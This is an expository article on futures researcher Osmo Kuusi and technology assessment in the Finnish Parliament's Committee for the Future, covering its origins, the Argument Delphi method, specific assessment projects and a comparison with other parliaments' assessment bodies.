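# Osmo Kuusi and technology assessment in the Finnish Parliament's Committee for the Future

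## How did the Finnish Parliament come to assess technology, and what was Osmo Kuusi's job?

The Committee for the Future is a 17-member standing committee of the Finnish Parliament. Parliament set it up in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. The committee discusses long-term questions with the government but handles no bills. It is also responsible for Parliament's technology assessment (TA), the study of a technology's likely effects on society to inform political decisions. Osmo Kuusi, a Finnish futures researcher, became the committee's scientific expert at the end of 1999. He advised MPs on how to study a technology and whom to ask, and carried out some of the studies himself.

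Much of the written history of Finnish parliamentary TA comes from people who had a hand in it, Kuusi among them.

### Technology assessment and its two models

Parliamentary technology assessment (TA) began in the United States, where Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972. OTA worked on requests from congressional committees, and a board of 12 senators and representatives from both parties oversaw it. Its staff drew on thousands of outside experts and interested parties. OTA closed in 1995. By then, according to Kuusi's *Technology Assessment* (2005), it took good TA to mean impartial research by neutral scientists into the positive and negative effects of a particular technology.

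Five European countries and the European Parliament opened smaller units in the 1980s. Miettinen, Eela and Rask (1999), in *The Emergence and Institutionalisation of Technology Assessment in Finland*, sort the national units into two models. France, Britain and Germany adopted the American model, which the researchers call traditional or instrumental. In this model, experts give MPs objective knowledge to help them make better decisions. Denmark and the Netherlands chose a participatory model. Their TA bodies had only loose ties to parliament and tried to involve the public in the debate. The best-known Danish method is the consensus conference, which lasts three days. Experts present their views on the first day, a panel of lay citizens questions them on the second, and the citizens write a report on where they agree and disagree on the third. The report goes to interest groups and the press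 as well as parliament.

The two models also had different origins. In the instrumental countries, the push for TA usually came from parliament, whereas in Denmark and the Netherlands it came from academies, socially engaged scientists, trade unions and ministries. Miettinen and colleagues suspect that a model's origin shapes its method, and Finland fits that pattern rather well.

### Proposals that left Parliament out

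Finnish officials first encountered technology assessment (TA) as a branch of economics. In the 1970s the Science Policy Council, a body under the prime minister, asked the public innovation fund Sitra to look into the subject. Sitra assigned it to Pertti Kohi, a young economist with a background in cost-benefit analysis. Kohi concluded in his 1976 report that the only major difference between TA and cost-benefit analysis was that TA also recommends practical measures. He proposed a unit in the Government Office or the Ministry of Trade and Industry, and a working group of ministries, unions and industry to get TA started. The plan included no role for Parliament and was not carried out. In a 1997 interview, Kohi recalled that specialists thought TA offered little that existing methods did not.

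Futures studies did better politically. In 1986, the year of the Chernobyl accident, 133 citizens petitioned for a futures research unit under Parliament, and 136 of the 200 MPs put a question to the government about the same idea. Prime Minister Kalevi Sorsa was unenthusiastic. A government-appointed committee then discussed parliamentary TA at length in a 1989 report, but recommended building up TA at VTT, the state's technical research centre, again with no link to Parliament. Miettinen and colleagues see TA as overshadowed by futures studies in these decades. This partly explains why Finland later put TA inside a committee for the future and never gave it its own office.

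The demand for parliamentary TA came mainly from Tutkas, an association of researchers and MPs founded in 1970 on a Swedish model. About half of all MPs were members, but only five to twenty attended its meetings, according to *The Model for Parliaments in the Future?* (Arter 2000), a study based on interviews and a questionnaire to the committee's members. One of its core members was Martti Tiuri, a former professor of radio engineering and an MP for the right-wing National Coalition Party. In a 1984 book he complained that busy MPs' knowledge tends to stay where it was when they entered politics, and he wanted professors to brief them.

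### A committee to answer a report

Tiuri's ally in this was Eero Paloheimo, a Green MP and engineer who had entered Parliament in 1987 saying that politics was too short-sighted. Paloheimo canvassed nearly every colleague in person over five years, and by 1992 he had a record number of signatures for an initiative on the future. Arter reports 167 signatures and Miettinen and colleagues report 168, perhaps because only one of the counts includes Paloheimo himself.

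The two accounts disagree more seriously about what he asked for. Miettinen and colleagues describe a demand for a permanent "Committee for Future Policy". Arter, who cites the bill, describes a constitutional amendment that would have obliged every incoming government to present its long-term plans to Parliament. Parliament's Constitutional Committee rejected the initiative in September 1992. It objected that several governments might hold office within one term, that a coalition that had just come through hard negotiations would write a poor report, and that no government should have to report on plans beyond its own term. The committee did want one report from the sitting government. Tiuri then drafted a compromise, which passed by 96 votes to 54. It did not amend the constitution, but required the government to consider binding rules for a report on the future at least once in every electoral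 term.

The first such report reached Parliament in autumn 1993, and on 28 October Parliament appointed a temporary committee to reply to it. The committee finished its reply in December 1994, treating technology as a side issue. In a dissent attached to the reply, Tiuri argued that science-heavy matters were too complex and alien for ordinary committees. He asked for a TA office inside Parliament to serve as the future committee's secretariat.

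He did not get it, and after the 1995 election Parliament did not at first reappoint the committee. According to Arter, TA was the main reason for bringing it back in February 1996, now chaired by Tiuri. Arter's source is correspondence with Tiuri, who had good reason to favour that explanation. The new government had also promised another report on the future, which someone would have had to answer.

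### The 1995 proposal and the missing institute

Parliament's administration appointed a working group in September 1995, after a budget initiative by 13 MPs with Tiuri as first signatory, and this group produced the plan for technology assessment. The group had 60,000 Finnish marks (about 10,000 euros). It commissioned a background report from VTT's technology studies group. Reijo Miettinen, who later co-wrote the 1999 history as first author, wrote the report there.

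The case for technology assessment was that MPs needed to understand how science and technology were changing society, and that Parliament needed its own knowledge before large bills and budget items arrived so that it could supervise the government. Miettinen and colleagues add that Parliament wanted to deal with European Union directives earlier.

The group looked for a model in Germany, where it visited TAB, the Bundestag's TA office. It had no interest in visiting the Danish Board of Technology or the Dutch Rathenau Institute, the two bodies that focused most on public debate. So the group had more or less chosen between the two European models before anyone wrote a proposal.

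A research institute in Karlsruhe runs TAB for the Bundestag under five-year contracts, and the working group wanted to copy this arrangement. It proposed that the Committee for the Future take responsibility for TA and rank requests from other committees. The committee would select an outside research institute to prepare and carry out the assessments, survey new technologies and promote TA in Finland generally. Miettinen's report named four candidates: Sitra, the Finnish Academy of Technology, the Government Institute for Economic Research (VATT) and VTT's technology studies group. It recommended the VTT group, which had produced the report.

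Sitra replied in April 1996 with a different idea of the institute's job. It thought the model could work if the chosen institute ran each assessment as a separate project and brought together the best experts for it, instead of using only its own researchers. Sitra offered to coordinate the projects if Parliament asked. Parliament accepted this way of working but did not appoint Sitra or anyone else as coordinator. None of the accounts gives a reason.

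TA therefore started in 1996–97 with much less than its planners had in mind. In December 1996 the committee formed a TA subcommittee with one secretary and an annual budget of 350,000 marks, about 60,000 euros. The subcommittee chose the subjects after hearing other committees. For each project, the committee appointed a steering group of a few MPs to supervise the work, with seats for other interested committees. A different outside organisation did the research each time, beginning with VTT, which studied genetically modified plants, and Sitra, which studied computers in schools.

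### The warning of 1999

Miettinen and colleagues published their history just after this first round and criticised how it had been done. Parliament had hired no permanent staff to organise assessments or develop methods. It contracted out each study ad hoc, on a small budget and a short timetable, so what one team learned was not passed on to the next. Few MPs took an interest, universities did hardly any TA research, and unions and civic organisations did not take part. Miettinen and colleagues wrote that Finnish TA risked "remaining a small scale and amateur enterprise". They also objected that the MPs and professors behind TA were mostly engineers, that the work served a national programme to build an information society, and that it largely left out the questions about democracy that had driven TA elsewhere in Europe.

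The three had a stake in this. Miettinen had written the proposal that Parliament only half followed, and Eela and Rask worked at the VTT group he had recommended for the contract. Rask had also helped to write the plant study. But their description of the staffing is sound. Kuusi also says that nobody appointed the institute. Jyrki Kasvi, the MP then in charge of TA on the committee, wrote in a foreword to Kuusi's report that TA could no longer depend on temporary solutions and random funding.

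On 13 December 1999 Parliament voted 96 to 73 to make the committee permanent, against the wishes of several party leaders and of the Constitutional Committee, which had opposed the change by 13 votes to 4. Supporters argued that nobody would take a temporary committee seriously. One MP told the chamber that an older colleague had warned him off "a bit of a hoo-ha committee" that might not last. About half of the members who answered Arter's questionnaire in January 2000 thought other MPs gave the committee low status, and the rest thought middling. The committee did not get a TA unit when it became permanent. Arter counted a staff of two secretaries and two clerks for all its work.

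### What kind of committee it is

Finland's other standing committees mostly handle the budget and bills drafted by civil servants, but the Committee for the Future handles neither. According to Koskimaa and Raunio (2024), in *Political Institutions and Long-Term Policymaking*, its formal main task is to prepare Parliament's reply to the Government Report on the Future, which the government issues once per electoral term on a theme it chooses. The committee otherwise sets its own agenda and runs what it calls its own projects, which include technology assessment. Salo and Kuusi, in *Developments in Parliamentary Technology Assessment in Finland*, list technology assessment as one of the committee's three key tasks, along with replying to the government and keeping up with advances in futures studies.

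The committee's counterpart is the prime minister, according to the Parliament of Finland's *Committee for the Future* page, whereas an ordinary committee usually deals with one ministry. In 2000, however, Arter still found no corresponding minister, only contacts with officials in the Prime Minister's Office. Most members serve on it in addition to a law-making committee. Its hearings are less formal than others in Parliament, and members argue with the experts rather than just asking them a few questions, as other committees do.

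In a written statement to the committee, Kuusi (2022) recalled asking officials and MPs abroad why their parliaments had no committee of this kind, or had tried one and given it up. The main reason he heard was that governments feared a rival. Kuusi, who took part in the Finnish committee's work himself, attributed its survival to a workable division of labour with the government and to a party system in which almost any coalition seemed possible, which gave MPs reason to listen to one another.

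### Kuusi's post

Kuusi had studied new technologies before he came to the committee. He was a researcher at VATT, one of the four institutes on the 1995 list, and had published three studies using the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts answers questions over several rounds, usually anonymously. The studies covered computer-based information services for households (1987), new biotechnology (1991) and materials (1994). In *Expertise in the Future Use of Generic Technologies* (Kuusi 1999), he drew on all three to develop his own version, the Argument Delphi, which collects the panellists' reasons and does not press them to agree. In the same book, he critically examined the large national foresight exercises of Japan, Germany, Britain and Austria. Foresight, the systematic study of possible futures, including opportunities as well as risks, was more his field than classical TA was.

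Parliament needed extra resources for TA and turned to Sitra, which is answerable to Parliament. Kuusi writes in *Teknologian arviointitoiminta eduskunnassa* (2004), the Finnish original of his report, that Sitra hired him at Parliament's wish as scientific expert for the year 2000. Sitra extended the contract through 2001, and then to the end of April 2003. From the end of that year he was responsible for an assessment of the future of Finnish health care. In his 2022 statement, Kuusi calls himself the committee's permanent expert from 1999 to 2011. Both he and Sitra document the early part of that period well. For the later years, he is the only source for his title, though the committee's entry in EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, a survey by the European network of such bodies, lists an unnamed permanent scientific expert who coordinates projects.

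His formal task was to write statements on suitable methods and suitable people for each assessment, and to take part in the work, for instance in the steering groups. In practice he did more:

- He gave a written opinion on every assessment from 1999 on.
- He sat with the steering groups as their permanent expert, alongside Ulrica Gabrielsson, the committee's researcher, who was their secretary. Between them they did the coordinating that the 1995 plan had meant for an institute.
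- He drafted the statements in which the committee gave its own view of finished projects.
- He took part in seven projects between 1999 and 2003, and bore the main responsibility for two of them, on technology for older people and on the human genome and stem cells.

This met part of the 1999 criticism, because someone now carried experience from one project to the next, thought about method, and stayed for years. But he was one person on short contracts, paid by a fund whose director, Antti Hautamäki, wrote that paying for permanent tasks fitted badly with its pioneering role. The arrangement also let Kuusi advise on how to do an assessment and who should do it, write the assessment himself, and then draft the committee's view of it. A research institute with several staff could have divided these jobs among them.

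Kuusi went beyond his contract as an adviser by encouraging committee members to write doctoral dissertations to deepen their thinking about the future, and by offering to supervise them. By his own account, this brought him into conflict with the committee's leadership in the 2007–2011 term.

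## What did the committee assess, and by what methods?

Between 1997 and 2003 the Committee for the Future assessed nine subjects. It studied technology for older people twice, first briefly and then in full, so the table below has ten rows for those years. Kuusi sorts the projects into three generations, and most of the details about who did what come from him. The last row is the health-care project, which ran until 2006.

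| Generation | Subject | Final report | Who did the work | Kuusi's part | MPs' part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Gene-modified plants in food production | 1998 | VTT | Before his time | Supervision |
| First | ICT in education | 1998 | Sitra | Before his time | Supervision |
| First | Technology for older people (preliminary) | 1999 | Sosiaalikehitys, a small consultancy | Before his time | Supervision |
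| Second | Knowledge management | 2001 | Riitta Suurla, Helsinki University of Technology | Statements, draft texts, steering group | Gathered material on visits, including to US universities |
| Second | Technology for older people (full) | 2001 | Sosiaalikehitys, VTT, Kuusi | Main responsibility | Weighted the criteria |
| Second | Energy 2010 | 2001 | VTT, Kuusi | Responsible for the method | 16 joined the expert panel |
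| Third | Social capital and ICT | 2003 | University of Jyväskylä | Statements, draft texts, steering group | Steering group |
| Third | Regional innovation systems | 2003 | Pirjo Ståhle, Markku Sotarauta | Statements, draft texts, steering group | Held meetings in four regions, wrote parts of the report |
| Third | Human genome and stem cells | 2003 | Kuusi, Martti Parvinen | Main responsibility | Steering group, visit to laboratories in Heidelberg |
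| Third | New and renewable energy (preliminary only) | 2003 | VTT | Opinion on the method | Steering group |
| Later | Future of health care | 2006 | Kuusi and four co-authors | Main responsibility | Committee adopted a position |

The first-generation studies mostly collected what experts already knew. For the plant study, a systems analyst, a retired professor of plant biotechnology and a philosophy graduate interviewed Finnish scientists and interested parties, and drew on foreign reports and opinion polls. Their 200-page report gave MPs a broad view of the subject. According to Miettinen and colleagues, critics complained that the study made no recommendations, relied on experts and paid little attention to consumers.

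Sitra paid 2.3 million marks (about 387,000 euros) for its study of ICT in schools, more than six times the committee's annual technology assessment budget. Nearly a hundred specialists reviewed research, surveyed administrators, teachers and students, and examined school development projects. Their eight reports ran to more than a thousand pages. Miettinen and colleagues found the material scattered, with a simple message that schools needed more information technology and a coherent strategy for using it. The study contributed to Sitra's renewal of the national information-society strategy, so the specialists were unlikely to question whether schools needed the technology at all.

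Kuusi arrived as the second generation of assessments began. MPs took a larger part in the work, and the committee tried methods from futures studies, mainly his own Argument Delphi.

### How Argument Delphi works

In an ordinary Delphi study, the experts see how the group answered each round and can revise their own replies, and the organisers look for agreement. Argument Delphi builds on the Policy Delphi that Murray Turoff described in the 1970s, and looks for different possible futures instead. As Kuusi describes it, the process has four steps:

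1. The organisers choose a panel of 25 to 40 people whose expertise complements one another's. They have to justify each choice with the whole panel in mind.
2. They interview each panellist, typically for two to four hours, on broad questions. Long interviews encourage people to argue in detail, and can bring out early signs of change that a questionnaire would miss.
3. They turn the interviews into theses or scenarios, and set out the arguments for and against each one without names. The panellists reply in writing, usually by email. They vote or give scores, and the organisers particularly want them to add further arguments.
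4. The panellists meet to discuss the results. People behave differently when they can see who is speaking, so the meeting serves only to interpret the written round, and the final report rests mostly on that round.

A method designed to reach agreement tends to lose a possibility that only one panellist in thirty sees. Argument Delphi shows that panellist's reasoning to the other 29, who can respond to it. But the organisers gain a good deal of influence, because they pick the panel, write the theses and summarise the responses.

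### Energy 2010

The committee first used the method as its main tool in Energy 2010, a study of the health effects of producing energy. Kuusi writes that the project was mainly meant to help Parliament debate whether to allow a new nuclear power station. A steering group of MPs defined the problem with the researchers, after hearing national experts on energy, radiation and the fine particles from burning fuel.

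The steering group then picked six specialists, three on radiation and three on combustion, who gave short written answers to 19 theses. One thesis claimed both that the problems of final disposal of nuclear fuel were unsolved and that disposal accounted for nuclear power's most significant health effects. Four specialists disagreed. A fifth found it hard to take a stand, because the technical solutions looked extremely reliable but nobody could test them over a realistic period. The sixth did not comment.

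Sixteen MPs and 20 other people then took a position on the theses, with the specialists' anonymous answers in front of them. The 20 comprised six researchers from universities and public administration, nine people from energy companies and large energy users, and five people who influenced public opinion. The organisers interviewed the MPs and emailed everyone else. They sorted the replies by group and opinion, and wrote a summary of the arguments on each side. In the next round, panellists checked the summary of their own side and could comment on the others. The final count on the waste thesis was:

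| Group | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent researchers | 0 | 5 |
| Energy companies and large users | 1 | 6 |
| MPs | 3 | 12 |
| People influencing public opinion | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 4 | 27 |

That leaves five of the 36 who took no clear stand or did not answer.

The MPs who agreed worried about transporting the waste, earthquakes, groundwater, ice ages, and human malice or stupidity. Those who disagreed argued that the Finnish bedrock was safe, that the real danger was in Russia, and that fossil fuels would burden future generations more.

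The 27 people who disagreed with the thesis did not necessarily believe that Finland had solved its nuclear waste problem, because the thesis contained two claims. A panellist could think the problem unsolved and still disagree because disposal was not the main health risk. The summary for the opinion formers who disagreed addresses only the health claim. The researchers' summary calls disposal technically well solved, but also "a major ethical problem". The panellists had also just read specialists who mostly rejected the thesis, and nearly half of the panel's outside members came from companies that produced energy or used a lot of it.

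The organisers made no policy recommendations because the subject was so divisive, and left conclusions to the committee. In its final statement, the committee did not list waste disposal among the most significant problems of nuclear power. According to Kuusi, the committee took into account that only a minority of MPs on the Delphi panel considered disposal one of the hardest problems.

The government made its decision in principle on the power company Teollisuuden Voima's nuclear application soon afterwards, on 17 January 2002, according to the report of Parliament's Commerce Committee (Talousvaliokunta), *Talousvaliokunnan mietintö 9/2002 vp* (2002). Parliament referred the decision to the Commerce Committee on 14 February, and seven other committees gave statements. The statement from the Committee for the Future (2002) quotes the decision, which named two possible sites, Loviisa and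 Olkiluoto.

### The dispute over anonymity

Some MPs felt that exchanging anonymous views with experts was manipulative, and preferred the ordinary hearings in which a committee questions an expert in person. Kuusi reports the complaint without naming the MPs or saying exactly what they objected to. He had designed the method and was responsible for it in this project, so his account comes from one side of the dispute, though he gives serious arguments for both sides.

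He argues for anonymity because of how people behave in meetings. A respected person can dominate, and others then keep quiet. People wait for confirmed facts or a majority before committing themselves. They find it hard to give up a position they have taken in public, and they hold back ideas that might make them look foolish. Listeners may also dismiss an argument because its author belongs to the wrong school of thought.

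But people who speak anonymously can contradict what they say in public, or make baseless or self-serving claims, without fear of being caught. Suspicion may also fall on the wrong person. Kuusi sees two further problems that matter especially in a parliament. Voters need to know what their representatives stand for, and MPs, who often cannot check what an expert tells them, have to judge how reliable the expert is, which they can hardly do without a name. In Energy 2010 this applied most to the six specialists, because the whole discussion started from their answers.

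Kuusi concluded that anonymity helps when people are proposing new ideas, or when strong feelings have split experts into camps. But he thought it might be better to name undisputed experts such as the six specialists. Other experts could perhaps stay anonymous only during the rounds of comments, if they did not object to being named later.

In November 2001, while discussing the project, the committee decided that oral hearings had to remain its primary method of hearing experts. It also wanted to develop new methods, including written ones, and to clarify the advantages and disadvantages of each. Argument Delphi could therefore continue as a supplement. Kuusi later wrote that the affair had nearly destroyed the credibility of the committee's technology assessment.

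### The genome and stem-cell panel

Kuusi left MPs off the panel for the next large Argument Delphi, on human genome and stem-cell research. He says he did so because the subject required special scientific knowledge and because MPs had criticised their role in Energy 2010. *Ihmisen perimän ja kantasolujen tutkimuksen haasteet päätöksenteolle* (Kuusi and Parvinen 2003) lists a steering group of MPs chaired by Kalevi Olin, but the group had little part in defining the questions. The questions came from a preliminary study by Parvinen, a professor at the University of Turku, from an earlier German assessment of genetic testing, and from Kuusi's interviews at the US National Institutes of Health.

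Kuusi also changed how the panel was chosen. He asked four well-known figures, one each for genome research, stem cells, ethics and business, to nominate five experts apiece in their own fields. Each group of five was to cover the range of opinion in Finland and preferably include someone who disagreed with the nominator on as many issues as possible. Leena Peltonen-Palotie, a leading geneticist, nominated the genome researchers. The organisers interviewed all the nominators and nominees for two to three hours each. Kuusi counts 26 of them, although four nominators and 20 nominees would make 24. Five more people joined the panel later.

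The interviews covered six areas, which the organisers divided into 33 issues. These issues included whether Finland needed to analyse its people's genomes on a large scale, what principles should govern genetic testing, and whether the country would benefit from its investment in the research. Panellists also rated how important each issue was, both in general and for Parliament.

In the written round, the organisers sharpened opposing arguments to provoke replies. Because the arguments were anonymous, panellists directed any annoyance at the organisers rather than at each other. Twenty-seven people responded, adding about 50 pages of comments to a 60-page questionnaire. The final report grouped the replies by type of expert, such as stem-cell researchers, philosophers and specialists in the business side of gene technology, so readers could at least see what kind of expert held a view.

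The use of nominators made the panel's selection more open than if the organisers had chosen the members alone. Still, most panellists worked on genes or stem cells, and one of their main questions was whether the country should build a new institution for genetic information. The philosophers and invited dissenters were the main safeguard against panellists answering out of self-interest.

The written round focused on that institution, a national gene information centre. Stem cells received less attention because the panel expected important applications only after 2015 and thought the immediate need was money for basic research. The committee then asked for a wider public discussion of the centre, and Sitra paid for a book, Kuusi's *Geenitieto kuuluu kaikille* ("Gene Information Belongs to Everybody", 2004). By Kuusi's account, television, radio and the press gave the book a lot of attention,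 and civil servants began preparatory work on its proposals. This is the clearest path from a panel to government action in any project of the period, though Kuusi is the only source for the civil servants' work.

### Older people at home: the futures table and the weighted criteria

The project on technology for older people, or gerontechnology, began with a problem and looked for technologies that might help. In the preface to the preliminary study, the Parliament of Finland (1999) wrote that an ageing population would need more services than public finances could readily provide, and that technology might help people to live safely at home. VTT and the consultancy Sosiaalikehitys then studied two examples, safety alarms and internet-based support for people managing their own illnesses. Kuusi's final report, *Ikääntyneiden itsenäistä selviytymistä tukeva tulevaisuuspolitiikka ja geronteknologia*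 (2001), put the technology in the context of wider social change.

To do this he used a futures table. Its rows are the uncertain factors that matter most for the question, and its columns are the different states that each factor might reach. His table had 11 factors with three states each, mostly over 15 years. Here are five of them, in simplified wording:

| Factor | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
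| 1. Yearly growth of the economy | At most 1% | 2–3% | At least 4% |
| 2. When baby boomers stop working | Early | Late | Some early, some late |
| 4. Unpaid care for older people | More than now | Same as now | Less than now |
| 5. Baby boomers' fitness for an active retirement | Mostly exhausted and frustrated | Good | Varies |
| 10. Technology for independent living | Limited use | Extensive use | Very extensive use |

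Each cell has a code, such as 1B for economic growth of 2–3%. A scenario takes one cell from every row. Three choices in each of the 11 rows give 177,147 possible combinations, most of which would make little sense as a story. Kuusi wrote up five scenarios. The one that continued the trends of 2001 had the code 1B, 2A, 3B, 4C, 5A, 6B, 7B, 8B, 9B, 10C, 11B.

In that scenario the economy grows moderately, but public-sector care workers are overstretched and retire early. The baby boomers are physically fit but mentally tired, and they want to get away from everything they did before. They avoid caring for relatives, expect good services for themselves, and spend much of their time abroad. Private firms bring in care workers from Estonia and Russia, and public services spend heavily on technology to make up for the staff shortage.

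Writing the story led to the conclusion that very extensive use of technology could be a symptom of something going wrong. A study of alarms alone would probably not have produced this conclusion. According to Kuusi, the committee took up the point that more technology was not always the best solution. He argued that the best technology policy for older people would be to help baby boomers keep going at work. The story follows the table only loosely, though. Under code 11B, the care workforce grows in line with the ageing population, whereas in the story technology allows it to grow more slowly.

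The committee's members also rated 15 criteria for judging the technology, from 0 (totally unnecessary) to 5 (of central importance). The highest average, 4.5, was for whether a solution promoted good contact among older people and between them and other age groups. Whether it benefited municipal finances averaged 3.2. The scenarios therefore concentrated on contact between generations and contained little about municipal budgets, even though the strain on public money had been one of the original reasons for choosing the subject. Rating the criteria let MPs influence the research openly and early, but also let them play down an awkward question.

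### Multiplying instead of adding

If a study scores a technology on several criteria and adds up the scores, a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. In his 1999 book on expertise, Kuusi proposed multiplying them instead. As Kuusi later summarised the rule, the usefulness of an innovation is roughly

impact × relevance × feasibility × validity.

Impact is the measurable change the innovation could produce. Relevance is how much that change matters to the people concerned. Feasibility is whether there are enough resources to carry out the innovation, and validity is whether the claims about the other three factors are true.

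The following scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, are invented to show the difference. Suppose the case for the fall alarm depends on a test result that turns out to be false.

| Invented proposal | Impact | Relevance | Feasibility | Validity | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall alarm | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Medicine reminder | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.0625 |

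Averaging the scores ranks the alarm first even though the case for it no longer holds, while multiplying them ranks it last because one score is zero. Multiplication fits the way innovations fail, since a device that nobody can afford to build helps no one, however great its promised effect.

However, small differences at the bottom of the scale can change the rule's ranking. If the alarm's validity were 0.1 instead of 0, its product would be 0.0648, slightly higher than the reminder's. An assessor would have to tell a very weak claim from a false one, which is hard when the technology barely exists. Kuusi offered the formula as a rough description of usefulness and does not mention any committee project that used it to score technologies.

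### The health-care project

The committee's largest assessment in the following years dealt with the future of Finnish health care. Kuusi says he had the main responsibility for it, but he did not lead every part. *Suomen terveydenhuollon tulevaisuudet* (Ryynänen, Kinnunen and colleagues, 2004) names Professor Juha Kinnunen as responsible for the preliminary study and lists Kuusi last of five authors. An Argument Delphi began in early 2005. *Terveydenhuollon tulevaisuus* (Kuusi, Ryynänen and colleagues, 2006), with Kuusi as first author, contains the final report and the committee's position on health care in 2015.

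Public finances, which had scored 3.2 in the gerontechnology project, were now a central concern. The Committee for the Future (2006) noted that Finnish health care was cheap by international standards, but expected costs to rise because people were living longer, treatments based on new technology were extremely expensive, and health workers had good reason to expect higher pay. Health care's share of GDP was 8% in 2006, and the committee suggested limiting it to 10% in 2015. It thought this possible only if the health service changed how it worked.

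VATT, which had shared the project's work and costs with Sitra, funded a follow-up study from 2006. Part of that study used the cost per additional year of healthy life to work out how much public money should go to new medicines, including one for Fabry disease, a rare inherited illness.

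## How did the results reach MPs, and how did Finland compare with other parliaments?

The Committee for the Future could not turn an assessment into a bill, and no other committee had to read its assessments. The Committee's influence depended on whether MPs learned something from them and used it elsewhere.

### From the steering group to the chamber

MPs learned most directly by taking part. Committee members proposed most of the topics and decided which to pursue. According to Arter, a steering group usually had six to eight MPs, half of them from other standing committees. For the plant study, the Committee for the Future invited the committees on agriculture and forestry, the environment and the economy. The steering group compared possible contractors' prices and told the chosen contractor to write in language MPs could understand. Each project could therefore leave a few informed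 MPs on the committees that would handle related bills.

Some steering groups also travelled, and the one for the knowledge-management project went as far as MIT and Stanford. Kuusi thought MPs who took part this closely were well placed to treat the findings as their own. But some of them lost their seats in 2003 and took what they had learned with them.

At the end of a project, the committee added its own political statement to the final report. MPs outside the project could attend the Tutkas seminars and half-hour lectures by experts, open to everyone who worked in Parliament. In December 1999 the committee also began a series of discussions with "experienced wise heads", drawn from a list of 77 people.

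Getting a report debated by the whole Parliament was harder. The committee could ask the Speaker for a topical debate, as it did in February 2000 on the future of work. It sent MPs background studies and briefed them the day before the debate. More than 60% of the speakers were members of the committee. Arter thinks this may show that they led opinion, but it could equally mean that few other MPs were interested.

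Paula Tiihonen, the committee's secretary since 1993, still called this procedure problematic eleven years later. She explained in *Revamping the work of the Committee for the Future* (2011) that the committee, unlike the Audit Committee, had no right to put a formal report on its own projects before Parliament. It has a stronger position when it replies to the Government Report on the Future, because the reply, unlike an ordinary TA report, can contain resolutions that the government must follow up. Maria Höyssä, a senior adviser to the committee, called these resolutions "its most powerful weapon" in *Our foreign partners (6)*, an interview published by the Rathenau Instituut, the Dutch TA body.

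Other committees can also ask for a statement. Höyssä said that the committee on European affairs did so when the European Commission proposed new rules on AI and digitalisation, and again when the EU planned to strengthen its foresight. In the second case, it had the statement translated and sent it to Brussels.

### Effects on decisions

The committee's favourite example is a report on the information society called "A Caring, Encouraging and Creative Finland". Tiihonen wrote that the government programme incorporated it "complete with name", while the committee's 2013 entry in EPTA's comparative table has "almost complete with name". Neither text mentions a measure that came from the report.

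The committee also points to its former members. Jyrki Katainen, who chaired it from 2003 to 2007, became finance minister and then prime minister (2011–2014). Juha Sipilä was prime minister from 2015 to 2019. People interviewed by Koskimaa and Raunio said that both continued to promote themes they had learned about on the committee and brought more long-term planning into government. The committee's effect on their careers is hard to establish. Katainen told Arter in 2000 that he had actively wanted the committee's "intellectual, value-oriented work", so he was interested in such questions before he joined.

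Committee members were fairly satisfied with their work. In Arter's survey, 73% thought the committee had been very or reasonably successful in bringing a long-term perspective to Parliament's decisions, and nearly 82% said the same about stimulating public debate. Only 12 of the 17 members replied, so these figures probably represent eight and nine people. A senior parliamentary official told Arter that the committee produced good reports and made MPs think further ahead, but "has not had any direct impact on the day-to-day business of legislation". Arter concluded that it was an agenda-setting committee. He thought the committee could not be credited with any greater concern for the future in government bills, because ministries had to write long-term strategies anyway and the Greens had been in the cabinet since 1995.

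Koskimaa and Raunio came to a similar view more than twenty years later. They identify three mechanisms through which a committee of this kind could influence policy:

- It can bring more people into the country's foresight work and keep them there. Researchers, companies and civic organisations can work with the Finnish committee without choosing between government and opposition.
- It can make the government's own foresight more open and accountable, because ministers have to present it to MPs who have studied the subject.
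- It can bring citizens into the work, for instance through online consultations.

Reasonable evidence supports the second mechanism. The committee asked the government to give ministries a larger part in preparing the Report on the Future, which Höyssä says the Prime Minister's Office had previously prepared alone. That change concerned how the government does foresight and had little to do with any particular technology. Koskimaa and Raunio judge the committee's direct effects on policy to have been "selective at best" and hard to separate from those of the wider Finnish foresight network, though they say they did not try to measure the effect on policy. They drew on 18 interviews with people from the committee, Parliament's staff and the Prime Minister's Office, so even this independent study relies heavily on insiders.

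Hanretty and Koskimaa (2025), in *A More Future-Oriented Legislature?*, used MPs' speeches to estimate how far each MP focused on the future. They compared the same MPs before, during and after their time on the committee, and found that membership had a statistically significant effect. This comparison helps with the Katainen problem, because an MP who always talked about the future would do so in all three periods. Their study is better evidence than members' opinions of their own committee, although an MP can talk more about the future without voting any differently.

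### Five other parliaments

In the second half of 2002, Kuusi visited five bodies that did TA for other parliaments. They were Germany's TAB, the UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), the Institute of Technology Assessment (ITA) at the Austrian Academy of Sciences, TA-Swiss, and the Danish Board of Technology. He compared them with Finland on a dozen points and asked the people he had interviewed to comment on the result. The table below covers five of those points. The amounts are Kuusi's, and some are rough estimates.

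| Body | Length of projects | Role of MPs | Quality control | Contact with citizens | Money a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAB (Germany) | About 30 months on average | Choose topics, follow projects as rapporteurs | Scientific director of the host institute | No public hearings | €2,045,000 (2002) |
| ITA (Austria) | About 18 months | Weak links | Academy members and ITA's researchers | Hearings in preparation | Probably similar to Denmark |
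| TA-Swiss | About 24 months for studies | One interested group among several | Expert panel for every project | Public hearings | Probably similar to Denmark |
| Danish Board of Technology | 4–18 months for larger projects | One interested group among several | Openness, debate, counter-experts | Public hearings are the basic method | About €1.7 million |
| POST (UK) | 1–3 months for short notes, up to a year for longer reports | Board, mainly of MPs, chooses topics and discusses results | Outside experts review drafts | No public hearings | About €300,000 (2000) |
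| Finland | About 18 months | Choose topics and take an active part | No clear practice | No public hearings | About €203,000 |

The Finnish total, roughly 130,000 euros from Parliament and 73,000 from Sitra, is about 10% of the German grant. Kuusi put the cost of a single full project at 125,000 euros, made up of 75,000 in fees for outside experts and 50,000 from Sitra. This was a quarter of the 500,000 he estimated for Germany. His German figure is somewhat low, since TAB completed three or four assessments a year, which works out at between 510,000 and 680,000 euros each. His Finnish figure, however, leaves out what VTT and the universities contributed themselves.

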